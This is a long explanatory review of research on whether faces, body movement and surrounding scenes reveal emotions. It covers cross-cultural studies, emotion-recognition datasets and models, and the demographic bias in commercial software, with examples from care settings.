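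Only fear, happiness and surprise had faces that were even moderately reliable and specific. Anger did not reach that level, though it had the most scenes of any category (128). The team also had a program group the scenes by their emotional content, without using the 13 categories, and chose the grouping whose faces matched best, which had 80 groups. Faces were reasonably consistent in 34 of these. In one of the 34, they resembled the expected fear face, and in another, a blend of fear and surprise. In one group the actors raised their cheeks, tightened their eyelids and lifted their lip corners, all parts of the expected happy face, but the scenes ranged over happiness, interest, pride and surprise.

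Actors want an audience to understand them, so one would expect them to use the stereotyped faces more than people do in daily life. These actors mostly did not, which counts against the idea of typical faces. It is weaker evidence about feelings, because readers of the scene chose the emotion label and nobody measured what the actor felt. Still photographs also miss how an expression develops, and a photographer choosing pictures for a book may prefer an unusual face to an obvious one. The groups that the program found are a weak alternative to the typical faces, because ten of the 12 most consistent groups contained only two to four pictures, and so few faces can easily resemble each other.

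### Other reasons for the same face

The evidence on specificity is thinner than on reliability. Neither version of the meta-analysis that Barrett and colleagues used could estimate overall specificity, because so few studies report false positives. But some expressions are clearly not specific to one emotion. People can produce the Duchenne smile, which combines raised cheeks with lifted lip corners (AU6 and AU12), on purpose when they are not happy. They often use it to show friendliness or submission, despite its reputation as the sign of real happiness. The frightened boy who smiles at the nurse could be doing this, so checking for raised cheeks would not reveal his fear.

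Even in theory, the faces expected for different states overlap. Barrett and colleagues reproduce a table in which Keltner and others propose faces for 18 states. A lowered brow, the only movement that the woman in the care home showed, is part of five of them: anger, confusion, fear, pain and sadness. The pain face shares four of the anger face's five movements, including pressed lips and a raised chin, but the eyes are tightly shut in pain and wide in anger. Software with no category for pain could easily label the pain face as angry.

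People readily agree about what faces express, but Barrett (2022), in *Context Reconsidered*, attributes much of this agreement to the usual method, in which people pick from a short list of emotion words, as they did in Ekman's 1969 study. In a 2002 meta-analysis, 95 per cent of the studies used a method of this kind, and Western participants gave the expected answer about 85 per cent of the time. When people can answer freely, they may take a scowl for sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to avoid company. Supporters of the idea that each emotion has a typical facial expression had reasoned that if everyone recognises an expression, everyone must also produce it.

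That objection weakens the recognition studies but doesn't make them worthless, since a misleading list could not by itself make people choose "angry" over "happy" for a scowl. The bigger problem is treating people's ability to recognise an expression as evidence that people make that expression when they feel the emotion. People also recognise a skull and crossbones as a sign of danger, but we can't learn from that how frightened people look.

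### From the laboratory to other settings

Field studies give results similar to those from the laboratory. Winning a match is about as clear a cause of happiness as researchers can find, but Barrett and colleagues report that only 8 of 55 judo winners in one study and 25 of 119 in another produced a Duchenne smile, the expected expression of happiness, just after their matches. All eight smiles in the first study came while the winner was interacting with someone. Across the two studies, contact with an audience predicted smiling better than how happy the fighters said they were.

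People come much closer to the expected expressions when researchers ask them to pose. In studies where students heard a short description of an event and showed how they would look, the poses for anger, fear and surprise were moderately to strongly similar across several countries. Barrett and colleagues suggest that such poses may reflect people's beliefs about their own expressions, which may not match what their faces actually do. There is also some evidence that separate brain circuits control deliberate and involuntary movements. A system trained on posed pictures may therefore learn a shared convention and then apply it to someone who isn't posing.

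The pooled figures come mostly from healthy adults in industrialised countries. Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured people's spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies.

### Checking the feeling itself

All of this assumes that researchers know when someone is angry. Barrett and colleagues found that studies almost never address whether this assumption is valid, and it is hard to see how they could fully answer that question. A bodily measure of each emotion would help, but no one has found one that works. Summaries of hundreds of experiments show no reliable pattern in the heart, breathing or skin for any emotion. In anger, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Brain-imaging studies have found patterns for fear or sadness that later studies did not reproduce.

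Researchers therefore rely on self-reports, observers' judgments or their own sense of what an event ought to make people feel. This can lead to mistakes with babies. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a biscuit, then moved it out of reach but left it in view. The babies scowled, and the team concluded that seven-month-olds could express anger. One of the researchers, Joseph Campos, later revised this conclusion with other colleagues, linking the same movements to unpleasantness and distress in general. Barrett and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which researchers using ultrasound interpreted the knitted brows of 20-week-old fetuses as distress, even though the mothers were at rest, the scan was harmless and the same fetuses also made smiling movements.

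In both cases, the face was a large part of the evidence for the feeling it was supposed to express. A carer makes the same circular argument by deciding that a silent patient is in pain because he grimaces, and then treating that pain as proof that grimaces mean pain.

Developers need a good independent measure of what someone feels to show that an "angry" reading is strictly correct, and critics need the same measure to show that the true link between facial movements and feelings is as weak as .30.

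### Three accounts of what faces are for

Paul Ekman is the best-known proponent of the basic emotion view. Keltner works in the same tradition, as does Jessica Tracy, one of the three who wrote the reply. On this view, anger, fear and some other emotions evolved to deal with recurring problems, and each has a typical facial expression. Some of these expressions may have begun as useful movements, since widening the eyes takes in more of the surroundings and wrinkling the nose lets in less of a bad smell. The view predicts variation around the typical expression, so not every angry person will scowl. It predicts larger departures when people hide their feelings or follow local rules about showing them.

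Some evidence supports this view. Most emotions occur with the expected face more often than chance would predict, people in different countries pose similar expressions, and babies born blind smile in fitting situations without anyone coaching them. But if the expected face is absent in three episodes out of four, people would have to hide their feelings very often for the view to hold. The Korean viewers in the iMotions study watched their sad clips alone, so they had less reason than usual to hide anything, yet their faces barely changed.

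Barrett, who holds the constructed emotion view, argues that "anger" names a varied collection of episodes, and that the brain constructs each one to suit the situation, using whatever movements are useful there. Someone might scowl at a rival, smile at a rude customer and cry in front of a manager, and be angry each time. On this view, a movement has no emotional meaning of its own and gets its meaning from its context. Barrett's favourite example is a photograph of Serena Williams, who seems to be screaming in terror but has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open.

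The constructed view predicts that faces will vary a great deal, and they do. But if typical faces existed, poor measurement could also produce a low correlation. To do better than its rival, the constructed view has to predict which face goes with which situation. Le Mau and colleagues note that earlier research had not set out to look for such patterns, and their own small groups of photographs are at most a first step toward identifying them.

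Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli defend a third account, the behavioural ecology view, which treats faces as signals of what people intend or want from others. A smile invites friendly contact and a scowl warns someone to back off, whatever the person making the face feels. The view predicts that faces will depend on who is present and what the person wants from them. The judo winners fit this prediction well, and so does the finding that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed "fear" face as a threat. The view has more difficulty explaining the faces people make when they are alone. If it is even partly right, a resident in pain may grimace less when no one else is in the room, which is when a camera would be most useful.

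The three accounts can overlap. The essay on Barrett and Ekman proposes that some reactions, such as laughter and the smile of pleasure, are as innate as vomiting, and that people learn from their culture how to group them under words like "anger". A laugh would then give information about a person's state, but it wouldn't prove that the person is happy, since people also laugh when they are nervous.

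In Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, a data scientist recalls that theorists interpreted the same results in radically different ways. He blamed datasets that were often too small and constrained to support any of the theories, and hoped that machine learning and larger datasets would do better. In November 2026, Barrett thought machine learning had not settled the matter. In Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026), she explains why context matters and what is lost when feelings are sorted into tidy categories. According to the article, a program in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83 per cent happy, 9 per cent disgusted, 6 per cent fearful and 2 per cent angry.

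More readings from programs trained on observers' labels cannot show which theory is right, because those programs start with the observers' categories. A useful test would need recordings of the same people in many situations, their own reports of what they felt, and a record of who was there and what had just happened.

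## What posture, movement and the surrounding scene add

A face alone may be weak evidence of what someone feels, so some software also measures how the body moves, and some analyses the whole picture, including the room and the other people in it. Both add information. But a system that uses the scene can also score well by reporting what people usually feel in such a place, which is little help when someone feels something else.

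### From joints to a label

In *ARBEE*, Luo, Ye and colleagues (2018) describe a system that recognizes emotion from the body. To train it, they cut 150 films into short clips and had online workers label the characters, choosing from 26 emotion categories and rating valence and arousal. The resulting Body Language Dataset (BoLD) has 9,876 clips showing 13,239 characters.

The software starts by locating joints such as wrists, elbows, hips and knees in every frame. A tracking program links each skeleton to the same person from one frame to the next. Someone near the camera appears to move further than someone at the back of the room, so the software divides all positions by the average length of the visible limbs. It then calculates how fast each joint moves and how quickly that changes. For a joint at position $p_t$ in frame $t$, the velocity and acceleration are:

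$$v_t = \frac{p_{t+15} - p_t}{15} \qquad a_t = \frac{v_{t+15} - v_t}{15}$$

If a hand moves in a straight line, covering 0.3 limb lengths in 15 frames and 0.9 in the next 15, its speed rises from 0.02 to 0.06 limb lengths per frame, an acceleration of about 0.003. Other measurements include the angles between limbs, the distance from the hands to the head and the size of the box that the body fills. Together, the measurements give 2,216 numbers for each person, and a classifier learns which numbers go with which labels.

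Video doesn't show force, so the software uses acceleration as a proxy. It keeps only the size of each velocity and acceleration, which discards most of the information about direction. A resident who reaches for a nurse and one who pulls away can therefore produce the same speeds. This is a serious loss, since *Unlocking the Emotional World of Visual Media* (2023), an overview of the field, treats signs of approach and retreat as important to emotion in the body.

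The measurements tracked arousal and very little else. The average acceleration of the hands accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in arousal ratings, while no measurement accounted for even 2 per cent of the variation in valence. The best tenth of the annotators showed the opposite pattern, matching the consensus fairly well on valence but not at all on arousal. The software can therefore detect that a man is waving his arms, but can hardly distinguish greeting his daughter from fighting off a carer.

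For the 26 categories, Luo and colleagues report average precision. The software ranks all the test characters by how strongly it predicts an emotion such as sadness, and the score is high when the characters whom annotators labelled sad come near the top. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of characters who have the label, which averaged 10.55. Software using measurements of the body's joints scored 13.59, and a neural network that worked directly from the video scored 17.02. The network scored 16.21 with only the face and 16.61 with the face removed. The body was about as informative as the face, but neither was very informative, and having both helped little. The low scores may be partly due to the labels, because the annotators could hear the dialogue, which the software wasn't given.

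### Which movements people take for which emotion

Melzer, Shafir and Tsachor (2019), in *How Do We Recognize Emotion From Movement?*, used Laban movement analysis, a system for describing movement that began in dance. Five certified analysts improvised short sequences from specified movement components, without being asked to express an emotion. The components for anger were strong, sudden, direct and advancing movements, which earlier work had found to strengthen anger in the people who performed them. The team blurred the analysts' faces and showed 113 three-second clips to 62 healthy adults, who chose one of five answers for each clip. The table gives the percentage of each answer.

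| Emotion linked to the movements | Happiness | Sadness | Fear | Anger | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 81 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Sadness | 1 | 79 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Fear | 1 | 23 | 51 | 9 | 16 |
| Anger | 3 | 4 | 26 | 47 | 20 |

Sudden movement multiplied the odds of an "anger" answer by 9.4. Odds differ from probability, so if 20 per cent of viewers would see anger in a clip without sudden movement (odds of 1 to 4), about 70 per cent would see it with sudden movement.

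Viewers mistook about a quarter of the anger clips for fear. Suddenness and the other anger components each made a "fear" answer less likely, so most of the confusion presumably came from clips with fewer of these components.

Drawing the body in had strengthened fear in the people who did it, but it made viewers slightly less likely to answer "fear" and quadrupled the odds that they would answer "sadness". Tightly controlled movement, also linked to fear, nearly quadrupled the odds of "anger". A frightened care-home resident who curls up in her chair may therefore look sad to onlookers, and one who holds himself stiffly may look angry. Software trained on onlookers' labels would make the same mistakes.

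Melzer and colleagues acknowledge that "attribution" would be more accurate than "recognition", since the movers weren't trying to express anything. People can see an emotion in a movement whatever the mover feels. A dropped head raised the odds of observers choosing "sadness" more than sevenfold, so someone whose head drops all day because of weak neck muscles may look sad without feeling sad.

### Winners and losers on the tennis court

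In *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions*, Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012) showed three groups of 15 people photographs of tennis players reacting to winning or losing a point. The known outcome of each point let the researchers check viewers' answers. People who saw only faces could not tell winners from losers, and rated both as equally negative. People who saw bodies, with or without faces, could tell them apart. When the researchers put winners' faces on losers' bodies, and the reverse, viewers' ratings shifted towards the emotion of the body.

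The viewers didn't realise how they were judging emotion. According to Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), 53 per cent of those who saw the face and body together said they had relied on the face. In a similar study, *Perception of emotion in the facial expressions and body language of athletes*, viewers who saw only the faces rated the losers as feeling more positive than the winners.

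The faces did contain some information about who had won. Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues coded four action units in the same 176 faces for *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?* (2015). Winners smiled more often than losers (27 per cent against 10) and more often had their mouths stretched open (53 against 32). A statistical model using those two movements classified 65 per cent of the faces correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. Human viewers did not use these differences, even after a hint that more expressive faces tended to belong to winners. Software that codes action units might therefore beat people at this task, though 65 per cent is a modest score and the team tested the model on the same faces they used to fit it.

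This is good evidence that bodies can carry information that viewers don't get from faces, and it is stronger for using an event as the reference instead of an onlooker's opinion. It's doubtful how far it applies to a hospital ward. A player who pumps his fist is standing, free to move and in front of a crowd. The photographs also came from a web search for players "reacting" to a point, which probably favours clear gestures. Much of what a carer has to notice is also less intense than the moments studied, when the face is, as Todorov puts it, like a stereo turned up until the sound distorts.

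### Adding the scene

The standard test of scene-based recognition is EMOTIC, a collection of 23,571 photographs that Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) present in *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset*. Online workers saw each whole photograph with a box around one person and chose from 26 categories, including pain and fatigue. More than a quarter of the 34,320 people have faces that are partly hidden or too blurred to use. The team's model processes the boxed person and the whole image in separate branches, then combines the two in its final layers. The table compares the average precision of the best body-only and best combined versions.

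| Label | Body only | Body and scene |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| Fear | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| Pain | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 8.1 | 19.7 |
| Suffering | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Mean of all 26 | 23.9 | 27.4 |

Including the scene greatly improved recognition of sadness and suffering, but did not significantly improve estimates of valence or arousal. One likely reason it helped is that some emotion labels are more common in certain places. Kosti and colleagues found that people on ski slopes were often labelled with "anticipation" or "excitement", and that sadness was more common in workplaces than in sport.

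Later systems score higher. *High-Level Context Representation for Emotion Recognition in Images* (2023) lists one that reached 37.7 using five streams of information, including body pose and the person's relationships with others. The paper's own model used a single context stream, with none specifically for the body, and still scored 30.0. The paper also describes EMOTIC as containing "real, felt emotions", although the labels are online workers' guesses.

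*A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context* (Abbas, Umair and Hameed, 2026) processed the scene with CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and their captions. The method scored 34.5 overall and 80.3 for happiness, but only 10.4 for fear, which is below the 2020 figure even though the overall score is higher.

Context also helps vision-language models. *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (Han and Gratch, 2025) used 100 videos of people reacting to the outcome of a game in which two players each choose to share a pot of lottery tickets or try to steal it. When GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, rated valence from the video frames alone, its ratings correlated at 0.20 with those of human judges. When it was also given the outcome of the round, the correlation was 0.58. The judges knew the outcome too, so some of the gain may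 have come from the model and the judges both inferring from it that a player whose partner stole the pot was probably unhappy.

### A child sitting still at a birthday party

Kosti and colleagues open their paper with a photograph of a boy whose face looks surprised when seen alone. The full picture shows him blowing out birthday candles, and they may well be right that he is probably engaged, happy and excited. But if a girl at the same party is sitting still with her hands in her lap, the cake and balloons look the same whether she is content to watch, feverish, overwhelmed by the noise or afraid of one of the adults.

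A formula that Han and Gratch adapted from psychology shows what can happen to her. It combines the probability of an emotion *e* given the face *f* with its probability given the circumstances *c*:

$$P(e \mid c,f) \propto \frac{P(e \mid f)^{w}\,P(e \mid c)^{1-w}}{P(e)}$$

The weight *w* runs from 0.5 for the least expressive faces to 1 for the most expressive, to imitate the human judges. When a player's face was very expressive, 82 per cent of the judgments made with full information were closer to what people saw in the face alone than to what they expected from the outcome. When the face showed little, face and outcome counted about equally. For example, the girl's face alone might suggest a 60 per cent chance that she is unhappy, and the party alone 5 per cent. If happy and unhappy are equally likely to begin with, a *w* of 0.5 gives a 22 per cent chance that she is unhappy, so the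 system would report that she is happy.

Guessing that a child is happy because the scene is a party may be sensible for an average child. Most children at parties probably are happy, and a system that ignored this would raise many false alarms. Context can also correct a misreading, as in Barrett's example of Serena Williams. But a picture of the room captures only a small part of a child's context. If one of 20 children at a party is frightened and the other 19 are happy, a system that answers "happy" for all of them is right 95 per cent of the time but has zero sensitivity to distress.

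Testing on EMOTIC can't reveal this fault, because its annotators saw the scene too. If they and the model both infer the emotion from the balloons, the model's answer is scored as correct. Abbas and colleagues warn that a model may learn to associate hospitals with sadness and playgrounds with happiness. They tried simplified versions of two methods for reducing such bias, and neither raised the score. They attribute this partly to the simplification. Another possible explanation is that a model that relies less on the scene agrees less with annotators who relied on it, even if it has become better at judging the person.

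*Visual and Textual Prompts in VLLMs for Enhancing Emotion Recognition* (2025) goes further, giving a vision-language model descriptions of the setting, the person's body language and the emotions of other people nearby. In one demonstration, the model classes a person in a mask as happy. At the party, such a model would treat the other children's laughter as evidence about the girl.

Researchers could directly test whether a model's answer depends on the person or the scene by placing the same image of the girl at a party, in a waiting room and against a blank wall, then measuring how much the answer changes. Aviezer, Trope and Todorov did something similar with faces and bodies. Researchers would also have to ask the girl how she felt. Benchmarks for conflicting signals exist, but Zhang and colleagues call the problem "underexplored".

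### Wheelchairs, blankets and stillness

Posture software has further problems in a ward or a care home. Most come from how it measures movement, and it would take trials with patients to find out how large they are.

Luo and colleagues included a film character only if at least three of six joints in the arms and shoulders were visible, so they would have excluded a patient with a blanket up to her chin. They replaced missing measurements with the number 1,000 and, in another version of the system, set missing joints to zero. This lets the software produce a label, but the label may then depend on the blanket, which a nurse scoring body movements on a pain scale could lift.

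The software makes a different error with people in wheelchairs. Measurements such as the distance between the feet reveal little about someone who can't walk. If a wheelchair user faces the camera, their thighs point towards it and look short. The software divides every measurement by average limb length, so underestimating that length makes all the person's movements seem larger than they are.

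The hands are the best guide to arousal, so anything that affects them can distort the arousal score. A man whose wrists are strapped to a bed may be terrified, but his hands barely accelerate, so the software is likely to rate him as calm. Spasticity, in which muscles tighten involuntarily, can make the arm jerk suddenly, which raises the score and may well look like anger to onlookers.

Stillness is harder to interpret than movement. A resident who lies motionless may be at peace, heavily sedated or too frightened to move, and his measured speed and acceleration are close to zero in all three cases. The scene doesn't distinguish them either, because the bed and the lamp look the same. A carer would learn more by checking when he had his last dose of sedative and whether he answers to his name.

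## Whether expressions mean the same across cultures and ethnic groups

People who argue about whether expressions are "universal" often fail to separate three possibilities. Suppose the woman in the care home grew up in Osaka and now lives in Chicago, where she is watched by software trained on pictures that Americans labelled. When she is miserable, her face may move less than an American's. It may move just as much, but in a way that Americans read less well than her sister would. Or the software may make more mistakes on Japanese faces because its training data included few of them. Most of the research is about how people read faces, so it provides little evidence about the faces they make and none about whether a product works equally well on everyone.

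### The faces people make

Ekman's best-known fieldwork was with the Fore, who lived in the highlands of Papua New Guinea and had met few outsiders. He read them short emotional stories and asked them to show how their faces would look. In the United States, 34 students then watched videotapes of nine Fore people and picked one of six emotion words for each pose. According to Barrett and colleagues, the students chose the intended word for 73 per cent of the happy poses, 68 per cent of the sad, 51 per cent of the angry, 46 per cent of the disgusted, 27 per cent of the surprised and 18 per cent of the fearful. Guessing would have been right about 17 per cent of the time.

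The evidence on spontaneous expressions, which people make without being asked, comes mostly from industrialised countries. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* and concluded that spontaneous expressions are largely the same across cultures, while posed ones vary more. In their table, however, eight of the 14 studies that looked only at spontaneous expressions found a cultural difference. These differences were in how often or how strongly people made an expression, not in which movements went with which emotion.

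The usual explanation for cultural differences is display rules, which are learned customs about which feelings to show, how strongly and in front of whom. In a classic experiment, Japanese and American students watched stressful films. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings with smiles, while the Americans kept the same expressions. A study of 84 athletes at the 2004 Olympics suggests that such rules take effect within a few seconds. Winners and losers from different countries reacted alike at first, but athletes from collectivist cultures, which put more weight on group harmony, then masked their emotions more than athletes from individualist ones. A camera that samples a face every ten seconds could easily miss the initial reaction that cultures share.

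Brow lowering, the only movement the woman in the care home showed, also varies between cultures. In a study of about 740,000 adults watching commercials in 12 countries, people in individualist countries furrowed their brows more. A detection threshold that suits Americans might therefore be too high for her.

Display rules come from upbringing rather than ancestry. One study in the review compared 163 three-year-old girls, including Chinese girls adopted by American families. The adopted girls made more disgust expressions than girls growing up in China. Software that adjusted its readings to a person's apparent ethnic group would often apply the wrong rules, because appearance doesn't show where someone grew up.

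The largest study supporting universality is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020), whose team included Google researchers. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* describes the method. English-speaking raters in India labelled 186,744 short YouTube clips, and a neural network trained on those labels learned to recognise 16 expressions, such as "triumph" and "pain". A second network sorted three million videos from 144 countries into 653 contexts, such as weddings and weightlifting. The researchers then checked which expressions went with which contexts in each of 12 world regions. "Amusement", for example, went with practical jokes in every region. According to Cowen in Emotion Researcher, 70 per cent of these associations held across regions.

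Barrett objected that all the raters came from one culture and had to choose from a list of emotion words instead of describing movements, so their beliefs could have influenced the network's output. This is a strong objection to the claim that people everywhere feel or see triumph in the same face, but a weaker one to the main finding. If the network reliably detects one pattern of movement and that pattern appears at sports events on every continent, the finding holds even if "triumph" is the wrong name for the pattern.

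More awkwardly, the network's labels didn't depend only on facial movement. It labelled anyone wearing sunglasses as proud, so the team discarded many of its outputs. Sunglasses are more common on ski slopes than at funerals, so cues like these could make expressions and contexts seem related even when the faces have nothing in common. The team repeated the analysis on another three million videos, taking the context from titles and descriptions, and found slightly weaker associations. This kept faces from influencing the choice of context, but clothes and lighting could still affect how the network labelled a face. Cowen says the study doesn't infer what anyone feels.

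### How people read the same faces

The case that people everywhere read faces alike began with experiments in which participants matched photographs to words or short stories. Keltner notes nearly 200 replications of the agreement found with word lists. But very few of those involved people with little exposure to Western faces. Barrett and colleagues found that, until 2008, claims of universal recognition rested largely on three papers covering four such groups.

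When people in remote societies matched faces to words or stories, all the early samples strongly supported the view that expressions mean the same everywhere. When people could answer freely, results varied, and only the link between smiling and happiness held up. Sorenson, one of Ekman's colleagues, reported that some people answered "she is just looking" or "he is stupid", and that the researchers then asked them for an emotion word. Their first answers may have been more informative, since people in some societies assume that they can't know another person's mind.

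Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, tested the effect of emotion words directly. They asked 54 Himba, semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia, and 67 visitors at a Boston science museum to sort 36 photographs into piles by feeling. The photographs showed six African Americans, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half of each group received no further guidance. The other half also heard the six category names, which the researchers repeated during the sorting.

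Without the words, the Americans made distinct groups of smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces, but mixed sad faces with disgusted ones. The Himba grouped the smiling faces and the wide-eyed faces, but not the scowling, pouting or nose-wrinkled ones. When describing their piles, Himba participants used an average of 2.4 action words, such as "laughing" or "looking", and 0.8 emotion words, while Americans used 0.8 action words and 4.5 emotion words. With the words, the Americans' groups matched all six categories, but the Himba's still matched only the smiling and wide-eyed faces.

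Gendron and colleagues call the effect of emotion words powerful, which seems too strong. They also computed a consistency score, the share of faces showing one emotion that participants put in piles where that emotion was the most common. Across both groups, the score was 54 per cent without the words and only 59 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the groups was clearer, with the Americans at 67 per cent and the Himba at 50. The Himba may have recognised only that some faces were pleasant and others highly aroused, since happiness was the only positive emotion in the set and fear the most intense.

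Trobriand Islanders often read the Western "fear" face as angry or threatening, which is harder to explain as a vaguer version of the Western reading. Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, showed six Western faces to 72 Trobriand children and adolescents aged 9 to 15. Half heard emotion words and pointed to the matching face. Everyone in this group chose the smile for happiness and 53 per cent chose the pout for sadness, but only 6 per cent chose the scowl for anger. For anger, 56 per cent chose the wide-eyed, gasping face, more than the 39 per cent who chose it for fear. The other half heard social motives, and 69 per cent of them chose the gasping face for a threat.

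The team then asked 58 other Trobriand adolescents and 58 Spanish ones which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78 per cent picked the gasping face, while the Spaniards most often picked the scowl (47 per cent). This version used a story instead of an emotion word, so a poor translation of "anger" can't easily explain the difference. The study shows that a gasping face may frighten a Trobriand onlooker. However, the faces were still photographs of Westerners, and nobody filmed frightened Trobrianders to see what their own faces do.

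People elsewhere also have trouble recognising fear, which is a particular problem for anyone hoping to detect distress. Barrett and colleagues report that among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, only 12 of the 27 people with the least outside contact reliably matched the gasping face to a story about fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception across two studies. The difficulty extends beyond remote societies. In a 1989 study by David Matsumoto and Ekman, Americans correctly identified photographs of fear 71 per cent of the time and Japanese participants 31 per cent. About half of the Japanese answers were "surprise".

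Photographs chosen in advance can only test the expressions researchers thought to include. In 2012, Rachael Jack and colleagues at the University of Glasgow instead had a computer generate animated faces with random combinations of movements. Fifteen Western and 15 East Asian participants picked the emotion they saw in each animation, if any, and rated its strength. The team used thousands of these answers to work out which movements each person associated with each emotion. The Western participants' expectations fell into six distinct groups, while the East Asian participants' expectations overlapped, especially for surprise, fear, disgust and anger. The team concluded that expressions are not culturally universal. The science blogger Neuroskeptic disagreed in *Facial Expressions of Emotion Still Culturally Universal*, and thought the same data showed that at least some expressions clearly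 are.

A later study by Jack's group is consistent with both readings. British and Chinese participants worked with many more emotion words, and the method produced 62 patterns of movement, with different patterns even for near-synonyms. The 62 patterns could be reduced to four broad types that the cultures shared. One resembled the standard happy face, one the surprised face, and the others mixed anger with fear or with disgust. People may agree on the broad type but disagree on the distinctions that most software reports.

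### The advantage of familiarity

People tend to recognise emotions more accurately in faces from their own national, ethnic or regional group. Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady established this in a 2002 meta-analysis and called it the in-group advantage. People still recognised emotions across cultures more often than chance would predict. The advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other, and majority groups were worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them.

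One explanation is that expressions vary between cultures as accents do, and people more easily understand the variations they are familiar with. A five-country study in the review by Gallant and colleagues found 104 culture-specific variations on shared poses, such as an open-mouthed pucker for positive emotions in India and a lowered head for negative ones in China.

The in-group advantage weakens some of the evidence against universality, because the Himba and the Trobrianders were judging foreigners' faces. A fairer design would have each group judge the faces of both its own members and the other group's. The advantage may also affect training data. The team behind RAF-DB worked in Beijing, but classed 77 per cent of the faces it collected as Caucasian. If its annotators were mostly Chinese, as seems likely, they were judging mostly out-group faces, and their labels may be slightly less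 accurate as a result.

Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, come closest to answering the objection about who does the labelling. They showed 4,659 faces to 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Each person photographed themselves mimicking some of the faces and rated what the faces meant, using 48 terms in one of four languages. A neural network learned each country's ratings separately, without being told, for example, that the Spanish word *enojo* means anger. It found 28 distinct kinds of expression, 21 of which had much the same meaning in all six countries. By the paper's measure, the six countries shared 63 per cent of the expressions' meaning. The other 37 per cent could reflect differences in culture, imperfect translation or sampling error. One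 expression meant awkwardness in three countries, determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela.

That is stronger evidence for shared meanings than labels from India alone. But the participants had to choose from a list, and people who answer online surveys with a webcam have probably seen many Western faces. Most of the team worked for Hume AI, a company that develops expression-reading software. Agreement between observers in six countries also doesn't show what the people making the expressions felt. A survey cited by Irish (2025), in *The Universality of Emotion*, found that 88 per cent of emotion researchers see compelling evidence for universals in "any aspect of emotion", which is a much weaker claim than that strangers can read one another's faces.

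### Whether software works equally well on everyone

Display rules alone can make software less accurate in one country than in another. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), viewers in North America, Europe and Japan recorded 45,231 reactions to short videos and reported what they felt. The researchers trained models to predict the average feeling each video evoked, using viewers' faces. When the models used one viewer's face, predicted and reported feelings correlated at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When they used the average of many faces, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80.

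Models trained in one of the two countries did worse in the other. They improved greatly once the researchers adjusted for how strongly people in each country moved their faces, because many expressions were much weaker in Japan. This suggests that unadjusted American software would tend to underestimate the misery of the woman from Osaka. Comparing her with her own usual face would be safer, because nobody would have to guess her culture.

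The study has two weaknesses. Only 61 people took part in Japan, compared with 1,332 in the English-language survey. The instructions also told viewers to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings, so the reactions were partly performances. The two groups might differ more without that instruction.

Ethnic bias within one country is a separate problem. In 2018 Lauren Rhue, a researcher in the United States, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players who smiled as much. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as their smiles widened. Rhue had no reports of what the players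 felt, so she couldn't tell which individual readings were wrong. But it's hard to see why Black players would be angrier than white players with the same smile. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion recognition from Face API, so the results for that service are now historical.

Newer models have not eliminated bias between demographic groups. *Faces of Fairness* audited six models in 2025, and the two most accurate were also the most biased. These were GPT-4o-mini, a small vision-language model, and a vision transformer, another recent design. Because higher average accuracy doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between groups, the stronger models that have since replaced GPT-4o-mini need their own audits.

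The usual test sets are poorly suited to such audits. In RAF-DB, 8 per cent of the faces are labelled African American, and the test images include only 74 fearful faces. If the same share holds among those 74, about six are Black. One more or one fewer mistake would then change the measured accuracy on fearful Black faces by about 17 percentage points. An audit of children's faces, or of a particular expression such as pain, would have even fewer images to use.

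### How an onlooker's bias becomes a label

Larger test sets would not be enough, because the people who label the faces have biases too. In 2020, Amy Halberstadt and colleagues showed 178 trainee teachers in the United States short clips of 72 children aged 9 to 13. Half of the children were Black and half white, and each clip showed one of six emotions. The trainees mistakenly saw anger more often in the Black children than in the white ones, and most often in Black boys. Trainees who scored higher on tests of racial bias were no more likely to make this mistake about Black children, but they were less likely to make it about white children. So screening annotators with such tests might not remove the problem.

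An earlier experiment by Kurt Hugenberg and Galen Bodenhausen suggests how the mistake arises. White Americans watched computer-generated faces change gradually from hostile to friendly and indicated when the hostility had gone. Those with more implicit prejudice saw hostility last longer on Black faces, which means a fainter scowl still looked angry to them. This kind of bias would mostly affect labels for faces that are hard to read, such as neutral or slightly tense ones, which are common in classrooms and on wards.

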